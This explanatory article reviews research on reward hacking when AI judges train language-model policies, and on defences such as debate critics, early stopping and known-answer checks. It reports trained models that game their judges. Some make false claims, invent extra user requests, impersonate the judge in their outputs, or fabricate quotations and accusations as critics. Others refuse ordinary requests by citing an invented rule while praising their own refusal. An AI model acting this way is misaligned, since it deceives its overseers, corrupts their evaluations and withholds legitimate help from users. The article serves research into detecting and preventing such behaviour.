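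When the small judges graded answers from 0 to 9 without reasoning first, they eventually gave most policies a 9, while those policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell sharply. Larger judges only delayed the fall. Giving a 14B judge rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b raised its agreement with the larger model from 41.7 to 60.9 (out of 100) before it was trained as a judge, and from 87.8 to 89.7 afterwards. But a policy trained using these rubrics deteriorated in the same way.

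An 8B judge that compared answers without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 90.0% of pairs, but a policy rewarded for winning these comparisons still ended up doing badly when the larger model judged its answers.

The researchers read the outputs and found that some policies trained with judges that reasoned before answering had learned to make false claims, even though gpt-oss-120b's approval rose throughout training in both formats and the problem had seemed solved. One policy, trained on grades, refused ordinary requests, cited an invented rule that prohibited them, and added a note praising its own refusal. It did this in all 100 examples they inspected. Another policy, trained on comparisons, claimed that the user had made extra requests, which its own answer met and the rival answer did not.

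This second trick also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge on the benchmark Arena-Hard. The policy, an 8B Llama model, scored 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts, while OpenAI's o3, a much more capable model, scored 86.8%. Liu and colleagues had used a separate judge to detect over-optimization, but it had the same weakness as the judge used in training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes related work in which reasoning made judges more accurate on fixed tests. That advantage shrank and often reversed when the judges were used to train a policy.

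In another experiment, comparing made the decline faster. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker Gemini model as its judge. The trained model learned to exploit the judge's errors to earn reward, which is called reward hacking, sooner when the judge compared two solutions than when it assessed one at a time, even with the same total number of judgements. The comparing judge often preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. The researchers had hoped that comparison would make the judge harder to fool, because a correct solution might expose the errors in an incorrect one.

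Part of the cause may be that comparison sets no minimum standard, so when both solutions were wrong, one still earned the full reward. The researchers did not test this explanation, and the experiment was preliminary. Judging solutions one at a time slowed the decline but did not prevent it.

Other experiments favour comparison. In a test covering five scenes, *ReinDriveGen* (2026) reports that comparisons produced more realistic vehicles in generated driving videos, while separate scores sometimes led to artefacts that the judge rewarded. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) reports much less reward hacking in a 70B model when the judge compared each output with a reference answer. But the reference was the known correct answer, which gave the judge information that an ordinary comparison lacks. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) finds the evidence inconsistent across tasks. Neither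 format reliably protects a judge from a policy that is learning to exploit it.

### Giving the judge a critic

Kenton and colleagues' main experiment tested debate as a remedy. One copy of the policy wrote a solution, and another wrote a short critique. The judge read both and decided whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of eight votes in its favour, and the critic got the rest. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

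Without a critic, the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

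With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Adding the critic therefore recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points lost by relying on the judge. It also kept accuracy near its peak as training continued, which matters more than the higher peak because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

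In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The main experiments therefore limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which may also have prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors.

When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning, the critic learned to invent quotations from the solution and put false accusations in bold or capital letters, which the judge often accepted. Even so, the judge did better with a critic than without one, and better still when the solver could reply. With a reply, the judge focused more on the mathematics, though the solver also began to use capitals and accusations.

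A critic that can tell whether a solution is correct may still struggle to convince a judge. Kenton and colleagues rewarded one version of the critic for classifying solutions correctly, and it learned to do this fairly well. Another version, rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, improved only slowly.

Debate has had mixed results with human judges too. In early experiments that Kenton and colleagues review, short debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy on reading questions. Later work found that debates helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were GPT-4 models. Hearing an explanation from only one side can be worse for judges than getting no help. In Wen and colleagues' study, the trained model's arguments made evaluators more confident but not more accurate, and evaluators more often said they were 100% sure of wrong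 answers.

### Stopping early and checking known answers

Developers can also stop training before the decline begins. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model that wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and an AI judge that compared each answer with its neighbours in a ring. The developers used the version from step 20 to limit drift, although the judge scored another version higher. By step 20, the model had gained 13.2 points on a coding benchmark, but the developers also saw regressions that persisted later in training.

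The same developers found that controlling length can also do damage. When they rewarded the shortest reasoning, the model stopped reasoning altogether. Steering the length towards a target cut reasoning by 60% and lowered the model's score on a mathematics test by more than 25 points. They settled on a one-sided length penalty, which preserved quality as rated by the judge.

Using several judges helps when they make different mistakes. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) notes that combining reward models reduces over-optimization but does not remove it, partly because the models share errors. In its own experiments, when judges shared a doubt about something, the policy learned to refuse to answer, and a jury did not prevent this.

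Known answers are the most reliable check, but developers do not have them for most open-ended work. They could mix problems with known answers into training and check whether the judge becomes less accurate on them. This should reveal tricks that work on any problem, such as impersonating the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that ways of fooling a judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did, which suggests that policies learn such tricks readily. The check would miss faults that arise only in open-ended work, such as leaving a trial with inconvenient results out of a summary of migraine research.
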